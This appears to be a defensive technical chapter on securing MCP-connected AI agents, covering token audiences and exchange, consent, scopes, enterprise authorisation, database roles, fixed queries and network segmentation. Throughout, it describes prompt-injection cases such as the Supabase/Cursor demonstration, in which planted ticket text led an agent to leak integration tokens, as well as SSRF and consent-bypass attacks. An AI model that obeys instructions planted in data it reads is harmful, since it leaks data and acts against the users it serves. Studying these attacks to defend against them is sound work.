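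Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which services accept from anyone who holds them. If an agent's token is stolen, the token's limits therefore apply to the thief too.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al.) treats a request for one token with several audiences (target services) and several scopes as a request for every scope at every service. Suppose an agent needs to read the payroll system and write to the company wiki. If its client requests one token for both services with both scopes, the agent can also write to payroll. Two separate tokens would grant only the two rights it needs. The specification advises clients to be careful about how many services they name in a request.

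Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends short-lived access tokens to reduce the damage from a leak. This mainly limits thieves, because a misled agent can use a token within seconds, before it expires. A thief with a stolen refresh token could keep getting new access tokens, so the guidance requires authorisation servers to replace a public client's refresh token each time it is used. Public clients are programs that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop applications. If a thief and the real client both use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails, which can reveal the theft.

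Tokens can also distinguish an agent from its user. Jones and colleagues contrast impersonation, in which the token identifies only the user, with delegation, in which a separate "act" claim identifies the program acting for the user. A payroll API that receives an impersonation token cannot tell a manager from her agent. If the token also identifies the agent, the API could let the manager delete a record but refuse the same request from the agent, and it could log their requests separately.

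### Binding a token to one service

Suppose a malicious weather server and a bank's server both accept tokens from the same authorisation server. If the tokens have no audience, the weather server can take the one it receives from a user's client and present it to the bank.

Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig's *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* defines a way to prevent one service from using a client's token at another. When the client requests a token, it includes a resource indicator, usually the web address of the service where it will use the token. The authorisation server records that service as the token's audience. If the weather server then presents the token it received to the bank, the bank rejects it because the audience is wrong.

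One approval from the user can still cover several services. In one of Campbell and colleagues' examples, a user approves access to her calendar and contacts together. The client then requests a separate token for each service, with only that service's scope. If a single token were valid for both services, the calendar service could use it to read her contacts.

The same technique can keep tenants apart. If each customer of a shared service has its own address, such as one ending in the customer's name, the client can request a token for that address only. If the service checks the full address, it will reject that token at any other customer's address.

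Model Context Protocol requires clients to include a resource indicator when they ask for the user's approval and again when they request the token. MCP servers must check that each token was issued for them. Some authorisation servers do not support resource indicators. The draft standard *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025) also points out that *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* doesn't require an authorisation server to confirm to the client which service a token is for. A client that requested a narrow token may be unable to tell whether it received one, so the MCP server's own check is important.

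An audience check stops the weather server from using its token at the bank, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending bank data to the weather server in a forecast request.

### Why MCP servers may not forward a token

An MCP server often has to call an API for the user, and the simplest way is to forward the token it received from the client. This is called token passthrough, and it works only if the API accepts tokens issued for a different service.

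Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for forbidding it:

- Anyone with a copy of the client's token could call the API directly, bypassing the MCP server's rate limits, request checks and monitoring.
- The API's logs might attribute a request to the wrong program, which would make an incident harder to investigate.
- Someone with a token stolen from another service could use the MCP server as a proxy to extract data.
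- If several services accepted the same token, an attacker who compromised one of them could use it at the others.

The guidance also covers servers that only forward requests. Their developers may want to add security controls later, which is easier if the client and the API have used separate tokens from the start.

Passthrough has one advantage over the shared key that some MCP servers use. The API receives a token that identifies the user, so it can apply that user's permissions instead of giving every caller the same access. Token exchange keeps this advantage without making one token valid at both the MCP server and the API.

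### A request with token exchange

In token exchange, which Jones and colleagues define in the standard RFC 8693, a program trades one token for another that suits its next request. Suppose the sales manager's company puts an API in front of its customer database, and one authorisation server issues tokens for both the API and the MCP server. When she asks which contracts end this month, the request could go as follows:

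1. **Agent to MCP server.** The agent's MCP client sends the tool call with a token issued for the MCP server.
2. **Check at the MCP server.** The server checks the token's signature, audience, expiry and scope. It would reject a token issued for any other service.
3. **MCP server to authorisation server.** The MCP server proves its own identity and sends the client's token to show whom it is acting for. It names the API as the destination and asks for permission to read contracts. It also sends a token identifying itself as the actor.
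4. **New token.** The authorisation server checks these credentials against its policy and issues a token for the API.
5. **MCP server to API.** The MCP server sends its query with the new token. The API checks the token and returns the contracts that the manager may see.

The two tokens might contain:

| Part | Token from the MCP client | Token from the MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | MCP server | Customer API |
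| Scope | Use the contract search tool | Read contracts |
| Lifetime | One hour | One minute |
| User | Sales manager | Sales manager |
| Actor | Assistant | MCP server, with the assistant as an earlier actor |

The one-minute lifetime comes from a similar example by Jones and colleagues. If an intruder found the second token in the API's logs an hour later, it would have expired. Even before it expired, the MCP server would reject it because it has the wrong audience.

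The MCP server must prove its identity in step 3 because otherwise anyone who stole the client's token could trade it for tokens to other services. The authorisation server can also restrict who may make the exchange. For example, the client's token might contain a "may_act" claim that names the MCP server as the only program allowed to act for the manager.

An attacker who controls the MCP server can still exchange the tokens it receives and gain access on behalf of anyone who calls the server during the attack, within the limits of the authorisation server's policy. A stolen shared key could be worse, because the attacker could use it to query every customer's records without waiting for anyone to call the server.

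The exchange does not link the two tokens, so cancelling the manager's original token does not necessarily cancel the one for the API. This is another reason to keep the API token's lifetime short.

Jones and colleagues say an API must base its access decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. The list of earlier actors is for information only, though it is useful in investigations. In the earlier example, where an agent passed a payment request to a finance agent, the payment system would treat the finance agent as the current actor. It could not refuse the request for having come through an agent that reads strangers' email. The authorisation server would have to apply such a rule before issuing the token.

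The API's authorisation server must issue a separate token for the API, but MCP does not require developers to obtain it through token exchange. RFC 8693, which defines token exchange, is not among the standards that the MCP specification lists. If another company runs the API, its authorisation server may not trust the client's first token. The user then usually has to approve the MCP server's access on that company's website.

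### Proxies that skip consent

An MCP proxy is an MCP server that gives clients access to another company's API. Many clients may connect to the proxy, but the proxy may use one fixed client identity when it calls that API. The other company then sees every request as coming from the same program.

Suppose a user connects a trusted assistant to her online files through such a proxy. The file company asks for her consent and stores a cookie in her browser recording that she approved the proxy. An attacker can exploit this if the proxy lets anyone register a new client and does not ask her to approve each one.

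The attacker registers a client and persuades the user to open a link that starts authorisation. The file company recognises the cookie and skips its consent screen, because the user has already approved the proxy. The proxy then gives the attacker's client access to her files. The proxy is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it applies her approval of one assistant to a program she has never used.

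To prevent this, the proxy must get the user's consent for each client before it sends the user to the other company. *Security Best Practices* requires a consent page that names the client, lists the permissions it requests and shows the address that will receive the tokens. The proxy must record the user's decision for that client and send tokens only to the address the client registered.

If the proxy sets the cookie that tracks an authorisation before the user has approved that authorisation, an attacker can bypass the consent page.

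Per-client consent still relies on the user to notice an unfamiliar client, but a program on the user's computer may be able to pose as a legitimate one. Many desktop clients receive their authorisation through a local address, and an authorisation server cannot tell which program is listening there. The consent page may therefore show a familiar name when a different program will receive access. The guidance recommends an extra warning for clients that use only local addresses.

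### Step-up scopes

Users and developers often don't know in advance which permissions an agent will need. With step-up authorisation, a client starts with a few low-risk scopes and requests more when a task requires them:

1. The agent calls a tool that its token does not permit.
2. The MCP server refuses the call and lists the scopes it needs.
3. The client requests a new token with those scopes, and the authorisation server may ask the user to approve them.
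4. If the request succeeds, the client repeats the call with the new token.

This can also interrupt an attack. If planted text leads an agent with read-only access to try to delete files, the user may see an unexpected request for that permission. If she reads the request, she can refuse it.

Servers must decide which scopes to request each time. *Security Best Practices* recommends requesting the scopes the current operation needs, along with related ones that are commonly used together, to reduce the number of prompts. But it also lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a common mistake, so developers must judge which scopes are related.

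### Requesting every listed scope

Under MCP, clients should request only the scopes they need, but a general-purpose client may lack the information to choose them. If a server does not specify any scopes when it first refuses a request, the client should request every scope in the server's published "scopes_supported" list.

*Security Best Practices* considers this compatible with least privilege because the authorisation server and the user can still decide what to grant. The published list should also contain only the minimum needed for basic use, so that a client that asks for everything on it gets only basic access.

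The same guidance warns against servers publishing all their scopes, because a client can request every one and receive a token with broad access to files, databases and administration. An attacker who stole this token could move between unrelated tools without triggering another prompt.

The fallback is therefore safe only if the server's developer keeps the list short. A careless developer can give every client administrator rights, even though the clients follow the specification. Developers can avoid the fallback by having the server specify the required scopes when it first refuses a client's request.

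### Scopes that accumulate

When a client steps up its authorization to get new scopes, MCP recommends that it request its previous scopes too, because the new token might otherwise lack permissions the client still needs. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as useful for long tasks, in which an agent may still be working long after the user's first request.

The drawback is that the token gains privileges over time. Suppose an agent uses a company's document server for three tasks:

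| Task | New scope needed | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Find the holiday policy | Read | Read |
| Correct a typing error | Edit | Read, edit |
| Send a brochure to a customer | Share outside the company | Read, edit, share outside the company |

The user then asks the agent to summarize some supplier documents. This requires only read access, but the token still lets the agent share files outside the company. If one of the documents contains planted instructions, the agent could follow them and share a confidential file without a new permission request. With a read-only token, the attempt would fail or prompt the user for approval.

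The step-up procedure adds scopes, with the user's approval, as the agent's work requires them, but it has no step for removing them when a task ends. The scopes may also remain after the access token expires, if the client uses a refresh token to get a new access token with the same scopes.

Keeping the old scopes is recommended but not required, so a cautious client could start each task with just the basic ones. Users would then have to approve more requests, and might stop reading them. As a compromise, the client could keep read permissions from one task to the next, but make a new request in each task that needs permission to share, delete or pay.

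### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In standard MCP authorisation, each employee approves each server. A company with 1,000 employees and 10 servers could need 10,000 approvals. The security team cannot easily apply one policy to them all, and an employee might connect a personal account by mistake.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an optional MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, moves these decisions to the company's identity provider, the service that handles its staff logins. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the process:

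1. **Single sign-on.** An employee logs in to the host application with her work account. The identity provider gives the MCP client an ID token, a signed record of who logged in.
2. **Request for a grant.** The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for access to a particular MCP server. This is a form of token exchange.
3. **Policy decision.** The identity provider checks the company's rules, which may depend on the employee's role or group. If they do not allow the connection, the process ends here.
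4. **ID-JAG.** If the rules allow it, the identity provider issues an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). This is a signed grant addressed to the MCP server's authorisation server, and the MCP server itself does not accept it.
5. **Access token.** The client presents the ID-JAG to that authorisation server, which checks it and issues an access token.
6. **Tool calls.** The client uses the access token to call the MCP server.

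The employee does not see a consent screen for each server, but the authorisation server in step 5 can still reduce the requested scopes or refuse the request under *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft standard for this type of grant. The draft also requires the server to check that the client presenting the ID-JAG is the one the grant names, so another program that steals the grant cannot simply present it as its own.

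Central control makes it easier to remove access when somebody leaves. The MCP documentation says revocation at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients, but this may not apply to access tokens that clients already hold. In one example from Parecki and colleagues, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours. Unless the company can also cancel that token, a former employee's agent might be able to use it until the next day.

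EMA also does not guarantee that a service can identify the agent. An ID-JAG must name the user and the client application, but naming a separate actor is optional, and the draft leaves the rules for that to future work. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing OAuth standards have no consistent way, across several kinds of token, to represent an agent acting for a user. Two agents in the same application might therefore look identical to an MCP server.

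When the MCP project announced that EMA was stable, Okta was the first supported identity provider, and Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code had added support. The server providers supporting it were Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. By July, the Agentic AI Foundation had also named Cursor, Docker and Zoom among the clients moving towards direct support.

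Administrators can have approved servers connect automatically when an employee first logs in. This saves time, but it can create paths that the employee never considered. If a company enabled one server from each of the seven providers and gave an agent read and write access to all of them, the agent could move data from one server to another along 7 × 6 = 42 routes, even though the employee might need only one server for her work.

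EMA controls which connections an employee's client can make and with what scopes. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* explains that it does not check individual actions after the client receives a token. An administrator can use it to let sales staff connect to Asana, but not to decide whether an agent should paste a customer list into a particular Asana task.

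### Changes to MCP's authorisation rules

MCP had no authorisation framework when it launched, and later revisions have moved it closer to standard OAuth practice. The table combines the history in Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, with the project's own change logs:

| Revision | Main authorisation changes |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation framework; developers chose their own methods |
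| March 2025 | Added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Separated MCP servers from the authorisation servers that issue tokens; required resource indicators |
| November 2025 | Added step-by-step scope consent and a new way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Strengthened checks on authorisation servers and clarified how clients keep earlier scopes |

After the June 2025 revision, MCP servers no longer had to handle user logins or issue tokens (Parecki, 2025). A company could instead use its existing authorisation server, and one security team could manage tokens for many MCP servers.

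The November 2025 MCP revision recommended Client ID Metadata Documents, which identify a client by the web address where its developer publishes the client's details. The older method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets a client sign up automatically and receive an identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates Dynamic Client Registration but keeps it for compatibility. A web address lets an authorisation server check more about a client, such as whether it trusts the domain, but an attacker can also publish a document, so proxies still need consent for each client.

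The July 2026 revision addresses an attack on clients that use several authorisation servers. An attacker who controls one server may trick the client into sending it an authorisation code from another. The client must now compare the issuer named in a response with the one it expected before using the code. This protection is incomplete because the revision encourages, but does not yet require, authorisation servers to identify themselves in their responses. Clients must also not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another.

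An MCP client finds the right authorisation server by following web addresses that the MCP server supplies. A malicious MCP server can supply an internal address instead, making the client send requests there on the attacker's behalf (server-side request forgery). *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients running on company servers block requests to private addresses and apply the same check to redirects.

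The July revision also removed protocol-level sessions. An MCP server that needs to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, can give the agent an identifier, called a handle, to include in later requests. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker who obtains a handle through prompt injection could use it as a credential. This would work on a server that accepts a handle without checking who sent it, which the MCP guidance prohibits. A server that links each handle to the user named in the access token would reject the attacker's request.

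The rules also apply only to servers that adopt them, because authorisation remains optional in MCP. Dhamsania warns that servers built in the protocol's first year may still reflect assumptions that later revisions abandoned. That is a reasonable inference from the dates, but it does not show how many servers are out of date.

### Static credentials still in use

A static credential, such as an API key in a settings file, usually lacks several of these protections. It may remain valid until someone replaces it, and a service may be unable to tell which user or agent is presenting it. Some API keys do have narrow permissions.

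The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026) reports that 51% of external actions by agentic chatbots used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth, and that 65% of those agents had never been used since their creation. Both figures come from Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents. The 51% figure may partly count actions that somebody configured but no agent performed. An unused agent can still be a risk, because an intruder who finds its key can use the key without running the agent.

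Internet scans provide weaker evidence about credentials. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026. That count does not measure how many of the services used static keys or accepted requests without a credential.

Some static credentials result from MCP's design, since local servers don't use its OAuth procedure and often rely on API keys. A company that adopts EMA for its remote servers may therefore still have long-lived keys on developers' laptops.

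Dhamsania reports that Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with minimal privileges even for internal MCP traffic. This would limit what an intruder could do with a token stolen from one internal server, although a server could still misuse the tokens it legitimately receives.

### Correct tokens in a misled agent

Suppose the online shop replaces its support agent's credentials with three tokens: one to read the support queue, one to look up orders and one to send email. Each token has the right audience, the minimum scope and a one-minute lifetime, and each names the agent. A stranger could still write a ticket that tricks the agent into looking up another customer's order and emailing out the result, because each service would receive a valid token that permits the operation.

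Narrower permissions would reduce the damage. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests let a client specify details that a simple scope leaves out. In an example from Parecki and colleagues, a client may read messages only at a particular location in a chat service. The shop could similarly issue a token limited to one customer's orders.

The shop's software would have to choose that customer before the model read the ticket, for example from the customer's login. If the software took the customer number from the model's output, a planted instruction could change the number. The authorisation server might then issue a narrow, short-lived token for the wrong customer.

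MCP servers also need their own access checks. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake. A server could compare the customer number in each request with the logged-in customer's number and reject any mismatch. But an agent limited to the right customer's orders could still send them to any address its email tool accepts.

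## Limits enforced by databases and APIs

A misled agent can obtain a customer's order only if the database returns it. The database is therefore the last place to stop a misdirected request, after the model has followed the planted text and the MCP server has accepted the token. The database can refuse the request regardless of how the model interpreted its input.

A database has little information for deciding whether to refuse an agent's query. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *MAP* that an MCP server typically logs in once and sends every later query under the same database account. The database checks each query against that account's rights, but it does not receive the user's request, the text that influenced the model or a description of the server's job. It can refuse a misdirected query only if someone has already set up the account without the rights that query needs.

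### The Supabase and Cursor demonstration

Supabase is an online service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. In 2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a support-ticket system built on Supabase. The system's developer used the code editor Cursor, whose agent reached the database through Supabase's MCP server.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that begins when a developer asks an agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, reads a private table of integration tokens, and copies its contents into a new message on that ticket, where the customer who wrote the ticket can see the tokens.

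Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a post by a company that sells access controls, identifies three database roles in this system:

| Who connects | Role | Support tickets | Private token table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Anonymous role | Write in own ticket, see replies | No access |
| Support employee | Support role | Read and reply | No access |
| Developer's agent | Service role | Read and change everything | Read and change everything |

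The service role is exempt from row-level security, the rules that limit which rows of a table a role can read or change. The database therefore allowed both the read and the write.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it says remains "fully enforced", but concedes that the MCP server in this case ran with higher privileges. Both points are accurate because the database applied its rules, which exempt the service role. Supabase also wrote in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way. The case was a demonstration, although *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) calls it an incident.

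Supabase had already tried to make models more resistant to commands hidden in query results. Its server wrapped the results in warnings not to follow such commands, and the company experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data, but acknowledges that many of its users build and run their applications alone, with no separate test database.

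### Accounts with more rights than the job needs

Many MCP servers request far more access than they use. Ma and colleagues examined 254 public servers for SQL databases and compared the rights in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code. Of these, 207 (81.5%) requested a broader class of rights than the code used. Forty-seven explicitly requested full control of the database, and 31 of those only read and inserted data. One server's instructions recommended an account with full privileges to read three tables of metadata.

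The comparison leaves out queries that exist only at runtime. A server that runs whatever SQL the model writes may need rights that cannot be identified from its code, so the 81.5% may include some servers whose developers wanted broad access, which an attacker can still misuse.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends a dedicated account for each agent, with only the roles it needs. An account for listing support tickets would need to read only the tickets and their messages. *Systematization of Knowledge* notes that no normal support workflow would touch the token table, and suggests monitoring for such reads. With such an account, the database would refuse them.

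Ma and colleagues also built MAP, a tool for MCP servers that share an account. It runs in the operating system of the machine hosting the database and gives each server a maximum permission level of read, write or administer. If a query exceeds that level, MAP blocks it before it reaches the database. In tests, MAP blocked the prohibited operations it was designed to recognise, added 28 microseconds to the average query and cut median throughput by 13.6%.

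MAP only works if the MCP server runs on the same machine as the database, and it does not restrict which tables a server may read. In the Supabase case, a read-only limit would have stopped the agent from adding the new message to the ticket but still let it read the tokens.

### What a read-only role leaves open

A read-only database role would have had the same effect. The agent could not have changed the ticket, so the attacker could not have used it to get data out. Willison describes this as removing one leg of the lethal trifecta.

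The tokens would still have entered the agent's context. If the agent could also fetch web pages or post to a public repository, it could send the tokens out that way. It could also use a working token to change data in another system, as the PocketOS agent did with a token it found in a file. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

Queries that only read data can also do some damage. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can lead an agent to run valid queries that use so much computing power that they slow the database down for everyone else. One way is to plant repeated values in a column that the agent uses to match rows from two tables. If a value appears 1,000 times in each table, matching on it produces 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million rows. A time limit on queries would contain the slowdown.

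### Read-only settings outside the database

Some MCP servers offer a read-only mode but connect to the database with an account that can write. The server then has to recognise every statement that might change the database, and the query language has many ways to do that.

In September 2026, Amazon Web Services disclosed two flaws in how its MCP server for PostgreSQL checked queries. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the server checked them against an incomplete list of prohibited inputs, so an outsider could change data by planting SQL in content that a user's agent processed. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a more serious flaw in the same check that could let an attacker run commands on the machine hosting the database. Both flaws affected versions before 1.1.7.

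Some MCP servers have failed to enforce read-only access to databases. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports a way around the read-only restriction in Anthropic's now-retired reference server for PostgreSQL. *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records a similar failure in an unrelated server.

AWS calls a dedicated database role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. For read-only use, AWS recommends granting the role read access only to the parts of the database the agent needs, and making its transactions read-only by default. The server's own check can stay as an additional layer.

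*SQL Query Engine* (2026), a system that translates questions into SQL, sets its PostgreSQL connection to read-only as soon as it opens. This is more reliable than instructing the model not to write, but less reliable than using an account without write permission. The account behind the connection may still have write permission, so an attacker who exploits a flaw to change the setting could then write to the database.

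Supabase's read-only mode runs every query as a read-only PostgreSQL user. It also disables tools for actions such as creating projects and deploying functions. These tools don't run SQL as that user, so a database role cannot restrict them.

### Row-level security tied to the end user

PostgreSQL makes two checks before a query can use a table, as Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains. Grants determine which operations a role may perform on the table, and policies determine which rows it may perform them on.

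PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives the example of a table of customer accounts in which each row names the responsible manager. A policy lets managers reach only the rows that name them. If 40 of the table's 10,000 rows name one manager, her query for the entire table returns only those 40. The database normally applies the policy before any condition in the query, so rewording the query does not help an attacker.

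Once somebody turns on row-level security for a table, ordinary roles cannot reach any rows until a policy allows it. Superusers and roles with a special exemption always bypass the policies, and the table's owner normally does too, so the policies don't restrict an agent that connects as one of these. Giving an agent read-only access doesn't guarantee that the policies apply to it. For example, Supabase's *Postgres Roles* lists a replication role that can read everything and bypasses row-level security, although it can write to only one part of the database.

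In the Supabase case, the result would depend on whose rights the database applied:

| Identity passed to the database | Token table | Tickets within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with full access | Readable | All |
| Support employee | Refused | All those the employee may read |
| Customer who wrote the ticket | Refused | That customer's own |

Row-level security tied to the developer would not have stopped the attack, because the developer is allowed to read everything. Tying it to the support employee would have protected the tokens, but planted instructions could still have led the agent to copy one customer's messages into another customer's ticket. Tying it to the customer would have prevented that as well. This approach follows David C's rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. It would suit an agent that answers one ticket at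 a time, but not one that summarises the whole queue.

The MCP server must pass the chosen identity to the database with each request. That identity should come from a verified login, and the agent's SQL must not be able to change it.

Even a correct row-level security policy can leak small amounts of information. PostgreSQL bypasses the policy when it checks that a reference from one table matches a row in another. An error from this check can reveal whether a hidden row exists, though not what it contains.

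### Views and replicas

A view is a stored query that users can read as if it were a table. The developer could create a view with each ticket's number, status and messages, and give the agent's account access only to that view. The database would then refuse the agent's requests for the token table. PostgreSQL can also restrict access to individual columns. In one PostgreSQL example, an ordinary user can read other users' names and home phone numbers but not their scrambled passwords, and a request for every column fails.

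By default, PostgreSQL reads a view's underlying tables with the rights of the view's owner. If the owner is exempt from row-level security, the agent may see rows through the view that it could not read directly. Views also can't remove secrets from free text, so a password that a customer pasted into a message would still be in the messages column.

A replica is a continuously updated copy of a database. An agent that queries a read-only replica cannot change live records, and its slow queries take up the replica's resources instead of the live system's. But a full replica of the Supabase database would include both the planted ticket and the token table, so the agent could still read the tokens.

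The contents of the copy therefore matter more than its location. If the developer copied only the ticket tables, the agent could not reach the tokens. Supabase recommends that development databases contain either no real customer data or obfuscated data. This works well for testing software, but a support agent needs current tickets from real customers.

### Fixed queries in place of free SQL

A developer can also write the queries in advance and let the model fill in only a few values, called parameters. In the Supabase case, the developer could have given the agent a single tool that returned the 10 latest tickets. The planted instructions could not then have exposed the token table, because the agent would have had no tool that could read it.

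Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, a server that connects agents to many kinds of database, supports both free-form SQL and fixed queries. *Tools*, part of Google's documentation, describes letting a model run arbitrary queries in production as "highly dangerous". Google considers its ready-made tool for free-form SQL typically safe only when a developer is involved, such as during debugging. This exception may be too generous, since a developer was also using the agent in the Supabase demonstration.

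Toolbox lets the application set sensitive parameters. In one of Google's examples, a tool looks up a user's flights, and the server takes the user's ID number from a verified Google login. The model cannot supply or change that number, so a planted instruction cannot make this tool return somebody else's flights.

The developer can restrict the other parameters to a list of allowed values or a numerical range. For example, if a tool accepts one of four ticket statuses and a period of 1 to 90 days, the model can make only 4 × 90 = 360 different requests. Someone can review in advance what these requests might return, which would be impossible if the model could run arbitrary SQL.

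Toolbox also has template parameters, which can insert table and column names into a query. They make a tool more flexible, but Google warns that they are prone to SQL injection and recommends restricting them to allowed values. The server itself can also have flaws, such as the SSRF flaw in Toolbox. Fixed queries are therefore safer when the account that runs them also has narrow rights.

The main drawback is lost flexibility. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need, and argues that agents should ideally be able to make arbitrary queries safely. Google itself still offers a tool that runs any valid SQL statement, including ones that change the database's structure or permissions (Google Cloud, *MCP Tools Reference*).

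How much an agent loses by being limited to fixed queries depends on its job. A support agent answers similar questions every day, so a dozen fixed queries might cover most of its work. A business analyst's agent is useful because it can answer questions that nobody anticipated. For the analyst, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent write its own SQL under a read-only account restricted to selected views, with no way to send data outside the company.

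### Permitted queries that add up

Each of these controls checks one query at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that a series of individually legitimate queries can reveal something that no single query would, and that conventional access controls may miss this.

Suppose a database view shows only average salaries. An agent asks for the average of a 10-person team and gets £50,000, a total of £500,000. It then asks for the average of the nine people other than Maria and gets £49,000, a total of £441,000. The difference between the totals is Maria's salary, £59,000. Refusing averages for groups smaller than five would not prevent this, because both groups are larger.

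Row limits have a similar weakness. *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows per query by default, mainly to avoid running out of memory. An agent could still retrieve 10,000 customer records in 200 queries. To prevent bulk theft, the limit would have to apply to the total an agent retrieves over a session or a day.

### The same limits in APIs

Many agents reach a service only through its API, so the API has to make these checks. Each API endpoint performs a particular operation. An endpoint that updates any field in a customer's record resembles free SQL, while one that changes only the delivery note resembles a fixed query. If the agent in Kale's PDF example had been limited to the narrower endpoint, the planted text could not have made it replace the email address on a customer's account.

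An API also needs to check authorisation for each object. A token's scope might permit reading tickets, but the API must still check whether the user may read the specific ticket requested. This kind of check fixed Quarkslab's medical chatbot.

When several organisations share a service, the API must also check that each object belongs to the right tenant. The access-control company AuthZed attributes Asana's cross-tenant exposure to a logic flaw in this kind of check. The check can fail even when each part of a request is valid by itself. Anthropic's *AI data-sharing opt-in bypassed by mismatched org and project* describes an AI feature in Supabase's dashboard that received the names of an organisation and a project separately. The feature checked whether the organisation allowed AI tools to read its data, but not whether the project belonged to that organisation. A member of two organisations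 could therefore apply one organisation's permissive setting to a project in the other, more restrictive one.

Supabase also separates developers from end users. Its main MCP server runs with the developer's permissions, and the company advises against giving end users access to it. A different server lets an application's end users connect through a REST API.

Some requests will pass all of these checks and still be wrong, so an API can limit how much harm they do. Suppose the shop's refund API allows up to £50 per order. An agent misled into refunding £50 on each of 100 orders would pay out £5,000, but a daily limit of £500 would stop it after 10 refunds. An API can also delay deletions, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident.

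The agent must not be able to lift such a limit. Supabase's MCP server requires confirmation of the cost before it creates a project, but the agent can give that confirmation by calling another tool. If the host does not ask the user to approve that call, a misled agent could confirm the cost and create the project. A spending cap in the customer's account settings would be safer, provided the agent cannot access them. Caps can also block legitimate bulk work, such as refunding everyone after a cancelled event, so an employee needs a way to raise them temporarily using a login that the agent does not have.

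## Separating networks, servers and agent sessions

A database or API can limit only the requests that reach it. Segmentation can stop a request earlier by dividing networks, servers or agent sessions so that a breach of one does not spread to the rest. The online shop could put its MCP server on a separate part of the network, restrict which files that server can open, or split the agent's work between sessions that share very little text.

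### Network segments for MCP servers

A network segment is a group of machines separated from other groups by a firewall. Without segments, an intruder who takes over one MCP server can try to connect to everything else on the company's network. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, gives an example from a Kubernetes cluster, which is a group of machines that run many programs under central control. A compromised server in the cluster contacts the cluster's control interface and lists the other programs and their secrets.

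Shen and colleagues recommend putting MCP servers in isolated segments and denying outgoing traffic by default. An administrator then allowlists the destinations each server needs. Suppose a company has 10 MCP servers on the same network as 40 internal systems. With no rules, the servers can attempt 10 × 40 = 400 different connections. If each server needs only two systems, an allowlist reduces this to 20.

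The allowlist also limits server-side request forgery (SSRF), because an attacker can only make a server contact the addresses it is allowed to reach. Shen and colleagues recommend also blocking the cloud's metadata service at the network level, so that nobody can use an MCP server to collect the machine's credentials. If a server legitimately gets its credentials from this service, the company has to either supply them another way or leave the service open and give the machine very few rights.

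### Egress proxies

Some programs have to contact addresses that nobody can list in advance. Developers often let these programs reach any public address and block the private ones, but this is easy to get wrong. Computers accept the same address in several formats, and a hand-written check may recognise only some of them. Model Context Protocol's security guidance advises against writing such checks. It also warns that an attacker's domain name may point to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the program connects.

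An egress proxy is a separate program that handles all outgoing requests. It can look up a domain name, check the resulting address and connect to that same address, so an attacker can't switch it. The guidance suggests tools such as Smokescreen, from the payments company Stripe. The firewall must also block any traffic that bypasses the proxy.

These rules control where a server sends data but usually not what it sends. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that had 1,500 downloads a week. In September 2025, a new version began secretly copying every email to an attacker. An allowlist would have had to include Postmark for the server to work, so it would also have let the copies out through Postmark.

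Network rules also do little to restrict the agent itself. Errico and colleagues write that network isolation "provides limited protection" when an agent can communicate with several MCP servers. The shop's firewall has to permit the connections the agent needs for its work, and a stranger can exploit those connections just by planting an instruction that the agent follows. Segmentation does prevent the email server from contacting the database directly, so an attacker who takes over the email server would still have to mislead the agent to reach the database.

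### The source of the 33% figure

Shen and colleagues write that Docker's analysis found that 33% of tools allow unrestricted network access. Docker makes software for running programs in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and network settings. However, Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) credits the figure to unnamed academic research and makes a narrower claim, that 33% of the servers analysed allow "unrestricted URL fetches".

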